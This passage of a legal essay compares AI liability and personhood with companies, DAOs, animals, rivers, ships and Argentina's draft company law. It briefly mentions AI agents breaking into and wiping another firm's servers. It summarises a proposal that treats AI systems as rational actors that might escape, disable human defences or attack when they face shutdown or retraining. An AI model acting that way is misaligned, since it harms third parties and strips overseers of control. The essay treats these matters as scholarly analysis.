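Courts can set limited liability aside and make the owners pay the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the veil. An American court usually asks whether the owner ignored the company's separate existence, for example by paying personal bills from the company's account, and whether keeping limited liability would be unjust. Having too little capital in the company counts as evidence for piercing, but courts seldom treat it as enough by itself.

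In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. William Carlton owned shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough to make Carlton pay. If the minimum was too low, the majority said, the legislature should raise it. The dissenting judge thought Carlton had deliberately set up companies that could not pay for foreseeable accidents. The pedestrian later alleged that Carlton had run the cabs as his personal business, and the courts let that claim continue.

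The majority was right that courts are badly placed to decide how much capital every business needs. A legislature can set a minimum for taxis because it has long experience of what taxi accidents cost, but it has no such experience with AI agents.

Robert Thompson, a law professor, studied about 1,600 American veil-piercing cases in 1991 and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of them. They did so less often in tort cases than in contract cases, which is surprising because a supplier can check a company's finances before dealing with it and an accident victim cannot. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in the same year that shareholders should pay for a company's torts in proportion to their holdings, but legislatures have not adopted the idea.

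English courts are stricter still. In 1990 the Court of Appeal refused to make Cape Industries, an English asbestos company, pay damages that a Texas court had awarded to people harmed by its group's asbestos. Cape had sold asbestos in the United States through separate companies, and the court held that a group may organise itself so that future liabilities fall on one member and not another.

Victims sometimes do better by suing the parent for its own carelessness. In 2012 the same court held Cape liable to a former employee of one of its British subsidiaries, because Cape had taken responsibility for health and safety across the group. The stranger could use a similar argument if the developer controlled how its subsidiary tested and monitored the agent. The argument would not help against a parent that had left a poorly funded subsidiary to manage by itself.

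### Organisations run by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that runs its affairs through code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. Token holders usually vote on changes to the code and on how to spend the DAO's money. Many DAOs have never registered as companies, and some founders hoped this would put them beyond the reach of the law.

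Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a trading platform through a company called bZeroX and then transferred control of the platform to what became the Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform. According to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*, the DAO never appeared in court.

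In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and take its trading site offline. *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023) reports that the court held that the DAO was a "person" that could break the Commodity Exchange Act. The DAO therefore had legal duties even though no one had registered it or given it limited liability. Orrick also ordered American web hosts that received notice of the judgment to remove the site, so the shutdown did not depend on the DAO's cooperation.

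Orrick's judgment named only the DAO. The CFTC had settled separately with Bean and Kistner, imposing a $250,000 penalty. The agency found them liable both for controlling bZeroX and as members of the DAO, because they had voted with their tokens. One commissioner dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (2022), Mersinger imagined two token holders, one of whom votes once, on a proposal that has nothing to do with the law. Under the CFTC's approach, only the voter becomes liable for the DAO's violations. A member who votes to make the DAO obey the law would take the same risk.

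Mersinger would have held the founders liable for helping the DAO to break the law, which requires knowing about the wrongdoing and intending to assist. This is a fairer basis for a penalty than having voted, and it would have covered Bean and Kistner, who set up and promoted the DAO. It would be less useful to a victim who wants compensation and cannot find out what each member knew.

Lido DAO pools customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps part of the reward. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO and four investment firms for compensation, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and Samuels apparently did not know where the third was.

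Nobody had clear authority to accept the lawsuit for Lido, so Samuels's side notified it through a post on Lido's forum, *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint*. Another post, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned token holders that a judgment like the one against Ooki was "a material risk". A company, Dolphin, then appeared in court and argued that Lido was only autonomous software and could not be sued.

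In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court rejected that argument. According to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 employees. Chhabria considered these "the actions of an entity run by people". Air Canada had argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate entity, while Dolphin argued that Lido was not an entity at all. Either argument would have left a claimant with only software to sue.

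Chhabria found that Lido could be a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business together for profit form one even if they do not intend to, and each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. Three of the investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were plausibly partners because they had taken part in running Lido or said they would. Chhabria dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged only that it bought tokens. The investors could have avoided this risk by choosing a form with limited liability. Some states now offer one for DAOs, including Wyoming, which has let them register as limited liability companies since 2021.

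Chhabria had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that anyone owes him money. Donoho's *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the court refused to send the dispute to private arbitration because the request came too late. In 2023 another California court allowed a negligence claim against people who allegedly held tokens in Ooki's predecessor. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) stresses that this ruling also involved "no finding of liability".

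These cases suggest that founders cannot escape the law by declining to register. If there is no company, claimants can sue the members, and they will choose members who are rich and easy to find. But a partnership requires at least two people or companies running the business together, so a single owner's AI agent would not be one, though the owner could still be liable as its user. If an agent had no owner, as in the hypothetical case of Lucy, treating it as a partnership would still leave no one who could pay.

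### What the comparison with companies leaves out

Legislatures could make an AI system a legal person, and Dewey's reasoning supports this. The usual argument is that companies are legal persons without minds or bodies, so an AI system could be one too. But an AI system with legal personhood would not necessarily be as accountable as a company.

When a company breaks the law, investigators can question its officers under oath and compare their answers. The board can dismiss a manager, and shareholders can replace the board. Prosecutors can ask a judge to jail an executive who took part. Someone at Acme Markets or Abbott Laboratories who fears being questioned, dismissed or jailed has a personal reason to report a dangerous warehouse or factory. An AI system may predict that a fine would reduce its profits, but it has no career or liberty to lose. If it were a legal person with no human officers,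 courts would be limited to taking its assets or having its software changed or deleted.

Defenders of AI personhood can reply that shareholders are often remote from the act too. A teacher whose pension fund owns shares in a food company knows nothing about its warehouses and will never go to jail over what happens there. The company is still a legal person, so the humans behind a legal person need not always be close to what it does.

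The reply is right about owners but overlooks officers. The teacher can be remote from the company's conduct because Park, as an officer, was not, or at least because the law did not allow him to be. Even shareholders who do nothing else contribute the money from which victims collect. An AI system without shareholders would need to get that money from its developer, its user or its own earnings.

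Companies are not always as accountable as this comparison suggests. In a large firm, responsibility for a decision may be spread so widely that prosecutors cannot convict anyone, and a subsidiary with $20,000 and an inattentive director may be little more accountable than an AI system would be. Some proposals would even allow companies without human members. A legislature could make an AI system more accountable by requiring it to have capital, insurance and a human officer who could go to jail for failing to supervise it. But that would recreate most of an ordinary company, which a developer can already register and use to run its software.

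## Animals, rivers and ships

Companies are legal persons because the status is useful to the people who own them and deal with them. The argument for extending it to elephants and chimpanzees starts from the animals' own interests. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an American advocacy group, relies on habeas corpus, a procedure that lets a detained person make the captor justify the detention to a judge. Its argument has four steps:

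1. Autonomy is enough to give a being the right to bodily liberty.
2. Some animals, including elephants and chimpanzees, are autonomous.
3. Habeas corpus protects the right to bodily liberty.
4. So habeas corpus should be available to those animals.

The group defends the first step by asking why humans have the right, and concludes that the reason is autonomy, not membership of the human species. Exceptional ability can't be the reason, because few people have Freud's insight or Lincoln's political skill. For the argument to work, autonomy only has to be sufficient for the right, so newborn babies, who have the right but aren't autonomous, may have it for some other reason.

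### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years when her case reached New York's highest court. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because the two were hostile to each other. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted her moved to a sanctuary, though it did not claim that the zoo had broken any animal welfare law. Its experts said that elephants are autonomous because an internal cognitive process, and not just reflex, directs their behaviour. That definition is broad enough to cover many other animals, and arguably an AI agent that plans its own steps.

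In June 2022 the court ruled five to two against Happy in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", however intelligent an elephant may be. She added that the writ normally leads to release, whereas Happy would only have moved from one kind of captivity to another. The legal personhood of companies did not help Happy's case, because humans act through companies, and companies take on duties in return for their rights. Even a company cannot use habeas corpus, since nobody can hold it in custody.

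DiFiore also worried about where a ruling for Happy would lead. Farmers confine pigs and chickens much more tightly than the zoo confined Happy, and she saw no clear standard for deciding which species could use the writ. She thought the question belonged to the legislature.

Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus on behalf of enslaved people while the law still treated them as property, so being property could not rule Happy out. He wanted a judge to weigh the value of keeping her confined against the value of releasing her. DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people "odious" and thought the weighing would depend on each judge's values.

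Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) describes the majority's reasoning as largely circular. That criticism is fair for one part of the reasoning, because the fact that no court had recognised the right before could not settle whether this court should. DiFiore's worry about farms is a better reason for judicial caution, although someone who objects to how farmers keep pigs might see it as a reason to grant the writ.

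### Later cases in Colorado, Michigan and Hawaii

Colorado's highest court ruled 6–0 in January 2025 that five elderly elephants could not sue to leave a zoo, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Elephants Aren’t People and Can’t Sue to Leave a Zoo*. The court said that reading "person" to include animals would be a "monumental change in the law" and that it would expect the legislature to make such a change explicitly, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights*.

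In October 2025 a Michigan appeals court ruled against seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Judge Matthew Ackerman (2025) gave the best answer so far to Wilson's historical argument. He wrote that enslaved people were always persons, and that the atrocity of slavery was that the law allowed others to own them. Freeing them corrected that failure and did not extend personhood beyond human beings. This explains why the comparison with slavery does not prove the advocates' case, though it leaves open why the law should stop at human beings.

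On 17 July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to review the lower court's ruling. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) asked the court to reconsider, partly because a court in Hawaii had already relied on the ruling.

The Hawaii case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu* (January 2026), Judge Keith Hiraoka held that the state's habeas corpus statute covers only "persons" and that the plain meaning of the word excludes animals. The other two judges on the panel agreed with the result and suggested that the Nonhuman Rights Project take its case to the legislature.

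Hawaii's Supreme Court took the case and heard argument on 9 November. A lawyer for the city called the request "a sweeping pronouncement that fundamentally alters our laws regarding animal welfare", according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

### Whether rights require duties

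Many of the judges who refused these claims reasoned that rights belong to those who can bear duties. A New York appeals court said in 2014 that chimpanzees cannot "be held legally accountable for their actions" and so should not have legal rights. Ackerman traced the idea to the social contract, in which people give up some liberty and agree to obey the law in return for the benefits of society. He quoted the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could not make covenants with animals because animals do not understand speech.

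The obvious objection to Ackerman's reasoning is that infants have rights but no duties. Justice Elizabeth Welch raised it in her dissent when the Michigan Supreme Court declined the chimpanzees' case, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). She argued that the reasoning would deny habeas corpus to people who cannot make decisions for themselves because of age or infirmity. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter in Happy's case, made a similar argument about humans without full rights and responsibilities, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes.

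DiFiore's opinion contains a possible reply: animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively". A baby cannot bear duties either, but humans in general can. This gives the right result for babies, but only by making species membership decisive, because the baby's rights then depend on what other humans can do and its own capacity for duties is irrelevant. Courts could say that habeas corpus is for humans, as DiFiore did elsewhere, without relying on duties at all.

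The reasoning also conflates two different links between rights and duties. In Hohfeld's scheme, the duty that matches a claim-right falls on somebody else. If Happy had a right to liberty, the zoo would have a duty to let her go, and she would need no duties of her own. Eugene Fahey, who sat on New York's highest court until the end of 2021, accordingly told the Hawaii court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026) that liberty should depend on an animal's autonomy, not on its capacity for legal duties.

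Requiring a capacity for duties would, oddly, give a court less reason to refuse rights to some software than to an elephant. Even if nothing can hurt it, software that can read a statute and adjust its plans to comply is closer to bearing a duty than an elephant, which can suffer but cannot follow a statute. The requirement suits contracts and property better than liberty, because someone who makes a contract expects the other side to perform it.

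### A chimpanzee in Argentina

Judge María Alejandra Mauricio of Mendoza, Argentina, had already reached the opposite result in November 2016, in the case of Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the city's zoo after her companions died. The judge granted habeas corpus, declared Cecilia a non-human subject of rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the following April.

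Mauricio dealt with the problem of duties by placing great apes in a category that Argentine law also applies to infants, those who can hold rights but cannot exercise them by themselves. She did not think this gave Cecilia the same rights as a human being. She also relied on the public's constitutional right to a healthy environment, which included an interest in Cecilia's welfare.

The ruling shows that a court can use habeas corpus to move an animal without deciding what happens to all farm animals and pets. But Mendoza tested the argument less than Happy's case did, because both sides in Mendoza had agreed on the sanctuary. The Bronx Zoo wanted to keep Happy and had a veterinarian who said that moving her would endanger her health.

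### The monkey who sued for copyright

Some American lawsuits on behalf of animals have relied on other legal grounds. In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia pressed the shutter of a camera belonging to David Slater, a British photographer, and took several pictures of itself. Slater published them. The animal rights group PETA sued him in 2015 on behalf of the macaque, which it called Naruto, for infringing Naruto's copyright.

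The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claim in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) because the Copyright Act did not allow Naruto to sue. The court held that Congress has to state plainly that animals can sue under a statute, and the Act does not mention them. It also held that the Constitution allowed it to hear the case. The Constitution requires a claimant to have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The court followed its own 2004 decision in a case about whales and dolphins, which held that an animal can meet this requirement.

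The right to sue is therefore separate from authorship. The court held that a macaque could not sue over a photograph, without deciding whether it could be the photograph's author. A legislature could let an animal sue over cruelty without making it an author. The same distinction applies to AI systems, although an AI system would first have to show that it had been injured, which is difficult for something with no property or welfare.

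The case also raised the question of who should speak for a claimant that cannot speak for itself. PETA settled with Slater while the appeal was pending, and he agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities that protect macaques. The judges refused to drop the appeal and doubted that PETA had been acting for Naruto rather than for its own cause. Naruto could not have dismissed PETA as a representative. A company that represented an AI system it had built could be even less independent, because it could alter what the system appeared to want.

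### A river with two guardians

In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, called Te Awa Tupua, to settle a dispute with Māori tribes who had contested the government's control of the river since the nineteenth century. The tribes regard the river as an ancestor. Parliament dealt with the problem of representation in advance by providing for two people to act for the river, one nominated by the tribes and the other by the government. A fund of NZ$30 million supports the river's health.

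The river became a legal person without anyone having to show that it was conscious or could bear duties. Its guardians can own property in its name, sign agreements and go to court, and the statute requires them to act in its interests. A trust or a conservation agency could also have done much of this, but personhood allowed Parliament to recognise the tribes' view of the river without giving either side ownership of it. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the laws Idaho and Utah passed against AI personhood also bar personhood for natural features.

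If a river has the legal right to sue, it can in principle also be sued. In March 2017 an Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things whether flood victims could now claim damages from those officials. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July. Naming a guardian gives claimants someone to contact but doesn't settle who has to pay them.

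### Suing a ship

Under maritime law, a ship can be sold to pay claims against it. Suppose a ship registered in Panama and owned by a company in Cyprus docks in Boston with its crew unpaid. The crew can bring a claim against the ship itself, which lawyers call an action *in rem*, and a US marshal will seize it. The owner usually offers a bond or other security to get the ship back. If nobody does, the court sells the ship and pays the claimants from the proceeds. The crew can therefore be paid without finding the owner or winning a lawsuit in Cyprus.

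American judges have sometimes treated the ship as the wrongdoer. In the 1860s the US Supreme Court considered a collision involving a steamship, the *China*, whose owner had been legally required to let a local pilot steer it out of New York. The Court held the ship liable for the pilot's mistake. In 1901 the Court held that an owner forced to take a pilot was not personally liable for the pilot's negligence, so a ship can owe damages when its owner does not.

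English judges no longer treat a ship as a person. In 1997 the House of Lords held that the real defendant in a claim against a ship is its owner. But English courts still seize ships and sell them to pay claimants, so the remedy does not depend on treating the ship as a person.

Seizing a ship to enforce a claim works only if the ship is valuable and stuck in port. Seizing a copy of an AI agent would give the claimant nothing to sell, and the owner could run another copy. Money in the agent's account would be a better target. A court can order a bank to freeze an account even if the court doesn't know who owns it, but it would struggle to freeze a cryptocurrency wallet if only the agent had the password.

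### Tigers, dogs and software

When an animal hurts someone, the law can make its keeper pay. The common law distinguishes wild animals from domestic ones. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable if the tiger mauls a visitor, even if the cage was sound. A dog's keeper is strictly liable only if they knew, or in some places should have known, that the dog was unusually dangerous, for example because it had bitten before. Otherwise the victim generally has to prove carelessness, though some American states have made dog owners strictly liable for a first bite.

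Under the wild-animal rule, liability depends on the species, regardless of the individual animal's record. In a 1957 English case, a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was normally as tame as a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a class are dangerous.

These rules avoid many of the difficulties of suing over AI systems. The victim does not have to prove what the animal intended or that its keeper could have predicted the attack. The keeper also can't escape liability by arguing that the animal acted by itself, because the rules are meant to cover that situation. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a keeper whose animal escapes remains its keeper until someone else takes over. A similar rule would have made OpenAI the keeper of its agents throughout the Hugging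 Face intrusion.

The wild-animal rule is hard to apply to software because it depends on species, and AI systems have no equivalent category. The same model can write birthday cards for one customer and break into networks for another. A legislature could impose strict liability for any system that passes a test of hacking ability, but it would have to revise the test often as ordinary models improved.

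The dog rule works surprisingly well for models that can be copied. One dog's bite is little evidence that its littermates are dangerous. But if one copy of a model breaks into a network, every identical copy probably has the same tendency when given similar tools and instructions, so a single incident can put the developer on notice about all of them. Customers may hear of the incident much later, if at all, so it would be unfair to assume they knew.

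After an incident, the developer may retrain the model, release it under a new version number and argue that the new version has never hurt anyone. A dog owner could make the same argument after sending the dog to obedience school, but a court would want evidence that the training had worked. Courts could treat the old version's record as notice that the new one may be dangerous, unless the developer shows that the update removed the danger. An update can also suddenly make a safe system dangerous, even if the customer has only left it running.

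The law of animals also assumes that the keeper is the person best able to control the animal. A breeder cannot change a puppy's temperament a year after selling it, so the law reasonably holds the new owner responsible. An AI developer can often change a system after selling access to it, and may be the only one who can. If the office-supplies firm were treated as the agent's only keeper, it would pay for the wiped servers even if the developer's latest update had caused the break-in. While the developer controls the updates, both should count as keepers, and each should be able to recover from the other according to who caused the danger. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download and modify is more like the breeder, and the person running the copy is the natural keeper.

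## Proposals to make AI systems legal persons

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could be a trustee, someone who manages property for others and has to compensate them for managing it badly. He imagined a human trustee who uses a program to choose investments. The program does so well that the trustee comes to approve whatever it recommends. Eventually someone setting up a new trust leaves the human out to save the fee and avoid the risk of theft.

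A trustee who carelessly loses a trust's money has to repay it, but a program has no money of its own. Solum answered that insurance could cover the loss. A trustee also has to use judgement when something happens that the trust's founder didn't foresee, so Solum considered limiting the program to simple trusts or leaving hard decisions to a human. None of these answers requires the program to be conscious. Solum dealt separately with whether an AI system might one day claim constitutional rights for its own sake.

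His answers suggest that an AI trustee could work, but not that it would need to be a legal person. A bank could act as trustee, buy the same insurance and let the same program choose the investments. The beneficiaries could then also claim against the bank's own money. Anyone who proposes legal personhood for AI systems has to explain what it would add to such an arrangement.

### Europe's electronic persons

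The European Parliament considered personhood as a way to compensate people injured by robots. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, it asked the European Commission to study six options. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Others included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund.

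Suppose a delivery company gives each of its robots €50,000, and one of them causes a pedestrian €300,000 of harm. If the robot and the company are both liable, the robot's money adds little beyond what insurance would provide. But if only the robot is liable, the pedestrian cannot recover the other €250,000. The resolution did not specify which arrangement would apply. Chesterman's worry that manufacturers would send victims to sue a machine with no money applies only if the robot is liable instead of the company.

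Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a similar objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but expected people to use such robots to shield themselves from liability. They also feared that a robot could violate someone's rights and leave the victim with no effective remedy.

Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation created by governments that bought and sold tin to keep its price steady. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not have to pay its debts. The governments later paid part of the money in a settlement, but the creditors had no legal right to it.

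In April 2018, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics published an open letter opposing the legal status of "electronic person" for robots. They argued that no existing legal model fits robots, because treating a robot like a natural person would give it human rights, such as dignity or citizenship, while companies and trusts need human beings to run them. They also accused the European Parliament of overestimating what robots could do.

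The point about human rights is the weakest, because a legislature can give an entity a few legal capacities without the rest. The complaint about robots' abilities is also less convincing now that AI agents have broken into another company's servers without human direction. The point about companies is stronger, because an electronic person might have no human officers to hold to account.

An expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 concluded that there was no need to make robots electronic persons. It reasoned that an electronic person would need its own assets, which would in effect cap liability at their value. Victims would then seek compensation from the people behind the robot, as they do from the people behind companies.

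The Parliament changed its mind on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on liability for AI, it said that harm from AI systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them, so the systems did not need legal personality. It proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. Under that approach, the delivery company would owe the pedestrian €300,000, or the legal limit if that were lower, and its insurer would cover the payment.

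### Partial status for limited tasks

In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner argued that software should have only the legal capacity its task requires. He thought that making software agents electronic persons would go too far, because most of them act for a person or company and have no use for property of their own. But he also rejected treating them as mere tools, because they make decisions that their users neither made nor foresaw.

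A program that makes contracts would count as its user's representative and could bind the user within set limits. If a program harmed someone while performing a task, its user would be liable much as an employer is for an employee. Teubner favoured an industry-financed fund for harm from many interacting systems where nobody can tell which one was responsible.

The stranger whose servers the office-supplies agent wiped could then recover damages from the firm without proving that the firm was careless. The concern that Bryson and her co-authors raise about liability shields is weak here, because the firm remains liable.

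The wholesaler might do worse if the agent had spent more than the firm allowed. The firm could argue that its representative had exceeded its authority, and the wholesaler would then have no human agent to sue instead. Teubner's scheme would need an extra rule to cover this case, such as making the firm bear the risk unless the wholesaler should have known about the limit.

A legislature could also get the same results without adopting the theory, by extending employers' liability for employees to cover software and leaving the software's legal status unchanged. Teubner replies that courts already strain the law when they treat a decision no human made as the user's own. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning in some contract cases, but a statute can specify whose decision it is without making the program a legal person, even a partial one.

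### A different bundle for each kind of system

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide up legal status further than Teubner does. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they treat personhood as a bundle, as Kurki does, and would fit its contents to the practical problem each kind of system poses, without first having to settle whether the system is conscious.

One of their uses for a bundle is to create an identifiable party that others can make contracts with and penalise. This could help with an agent like Lucy, the hypothetical system that pays its own bills and has no traceable owner. Suppose a state let such an agent register if it deposited $100,000 and gave an address for lawsuits. Customers could check the register, and a court could pay victims from the deposit.

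The deposit matters more than the legal status, because if registration were free, an agent that faced a fine could abandon its identity and register again under another name. An agent might also keep its identity to protect a long record of honest dealing, but a new agent would have no such record. An agent built for crime would have no reason to register, so the scheme would mainly cover the agents that cause the least trouble.

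Leibo and colleagues also see personhood as a possible problem. Developers can design a chatbot to seem like a person so that lonely users become attached to it and keep paying. Their approach lets lawmakers discourage such designs while still making a trading agent answer for its debts.

The flexibility is also a risk, because whoever designs the bundle can leave things out. Developers would have good reason to lobby for a bundle that let AI systems own property and make contracts without holding much money to cover the harm they caused. Bryson and her co-authors' objection is strongest against such a bundle. Requiring a system to have assets or insurance to match its likely harms before it could receive rights would reduce the danger, although lawmakers would have to estimate those harms.

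### Rights that give AI systems a reason to cooperate

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that humans and future AI systems with goals of their own would each have reason to strike first. Humans might shut a system down or retrain it, and the system might try to escape or disable human defences.

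They use game theory to explain why. In this simplified version, the first number in each cell is how well humans do and the second is how well the AI system does:

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the system keeps the peace, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace too. If the system attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the system does, and the same holds for the system. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping the peace. Promising peace would not help, since either side would gain by breaking the promise.

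Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that humans and AI systems would have more reason not to attack each other. A system could then sell its work and keep what it earned. Each sale would be small, but both sides would lose all their future trade if either attacked. They think a right not to be switched off would do less on its own, because humans would gain nothing by respecting it.

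Suppose trade is worth 2 to each side every month, and each month there is a 90 per cent chance that it will continue into the next. The expected total value of trade to each side is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 20. If a successful attack is worth 15, both sides prefer to trade. If the chance of continuing is only 80 per cent, trade is worth 10 and both prefer to attack.

The proposal therefore depends partly on how long an AI system expects to remain in use. Developers replace their models often, and a system that expected to be retired within months would have little future trade to lose. Letting it keep its property after retirement would help only if that property could still further its goals. Trade would also be worth less to a system that could do nearly everything more cheaply than humans.

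Property creates a further risk, because a system with money could rent more servers, copy itself and hire people, all of which would make an attack easier. Salib and Goldstein's argument works best for systems that are capable enough to trade but not strong enough to win a conflict, and nobody knows how long AI systems would stay in that range. Their proposal also does not apply to software that does not pursue lasting goals. Chesterman's advice that states should refrain for now from making AI systems legal persons seems right for most current systems.

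### A company without members

These proposals all need new laws. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing law already lets software use most of the capacities of a legal person, through a limited liability company (LLC). His method has three steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder writes an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
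3. The founder leaves, and the company carries on without any members.

The company, not the program, is the legal person, but the program decides what the company buys, signs and sues over, and no human has the power to overrule the program.

The last step is legally difficult because, under a model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves if it has no members for 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, a critic, doubts that courts would read the statutes in a way their drafters plainly did not intend. Bayern's alternative is to set up two companies that own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either.

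In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned that companies controlled by algorithms would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest would help them most. A company would also give an algorithm a legal identity, so people who dealt with it might not realise that no human was in charge.

LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent companies from operating with no human behind them. Company registries often do not know who controls the companies they register. States and countries compete for registration fees, and a company can move its registration to wherever the rules are loosest and still do business elsewhere. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a recent duty to report their real owners, which makes such companies harder to find.

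The warning probably overstates how much a criminal would gain. Someone who wants to hide behind an ordinary company can already pay a stranger to act as its director. Banks have to identify the people behind a company before they open an account, and a company with nobody behind it should fail that check. A criminal who used only cryptocurrency could avoid the banks, but would then have less need for a company.

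### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants company law to provide for businesses run by software. President Javier Milei has promoted what he calls non-human corporations. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as entities that can hold assets and sign contracts, are run by AI agents or robots, and need not have human shareholders.

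The historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned against such companies at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He argued that companies and rivers are already legal persons in some countries, but that humans make decisions for them. An AI system could make a company's decisions by itself.

The government's May draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, is more conventional than Milei's description. Under Article 14, a company of any type is "automated" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its articles of association and include the word *Automatizada* in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause to others.

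This definition depends on whether the company has staff. Two sisters whose software does all the work of their business could register the business as an automated company, even if they checked the software every day. Article 1 also requires every company to have at least one member, a person who contributes to it and shares in its profits and losses. Stanciuc writes that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders, which goes further than the draft.

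An AI system could not be the required member, because the draft does not make it a person. Under Article 3, the legal person is the company. Legal scholars have therefore denied that the bill gives AI systems personhood. They are right about the text, but this does not answer Harari's concern about who makes the decisions. Bayern showed that software can use a company's legal capacities without having any of its own.

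The draft may make Bayern's alternative possible. The required member can be another company, and Article 24 allows companies with a single member to be members of one another. A founder could set up two automated companies and transfer the shares in each to the other. Argentina's current 1972 law prohibits forming companies through such reciprocal shareholdings. The draft would repeal that law, and the draft's section on relations between companies contains no similar ban.

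Article 3 lets courts pierce the corporate veil if someone uses a company to break the law or defeat other people's rights, and the claimant does not have to prove an intention to defraud. The members and controllers may have to pay, and so may anyone else who arranged the scheme in bad faith. A court could use this against a founder who had kept control or meant to escape liability, but it would be harder to use against one who had honestly given up control and whose software later did something unexpected.

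Article 14 gives victims one advantage, because an automated company could hardly argue, as Air Canada did about its chatbot, that the software was responsible for itself. But an ordinary company would probably lose that argument too. The article does not require minimum capital or insurance, and under Article 18 the members risk only what they agreed to contribute. An automated company might own little besides a subscription to an AI model, and it would have no employees to tell investigators what had gone wrong.

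### The blockchain version

Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) like Ooki and Lido. Members can hold their shares as digital tokens. The code must ensure that only people whose identity has been checked can acquire them, and the registry can cancel the registration of a DAO whose code fails to do this.

A DAO needs at least one human as its legal representative, who deals with outsiders and binds the DAO whenever an act requires a human. The DAO uses its own assets to pay for harm, including harm that its code causes automatically. The representative is personally liable only for deliberately causing harm, abusing their powers, or breaking the law, the DAO's rules or its instructions.

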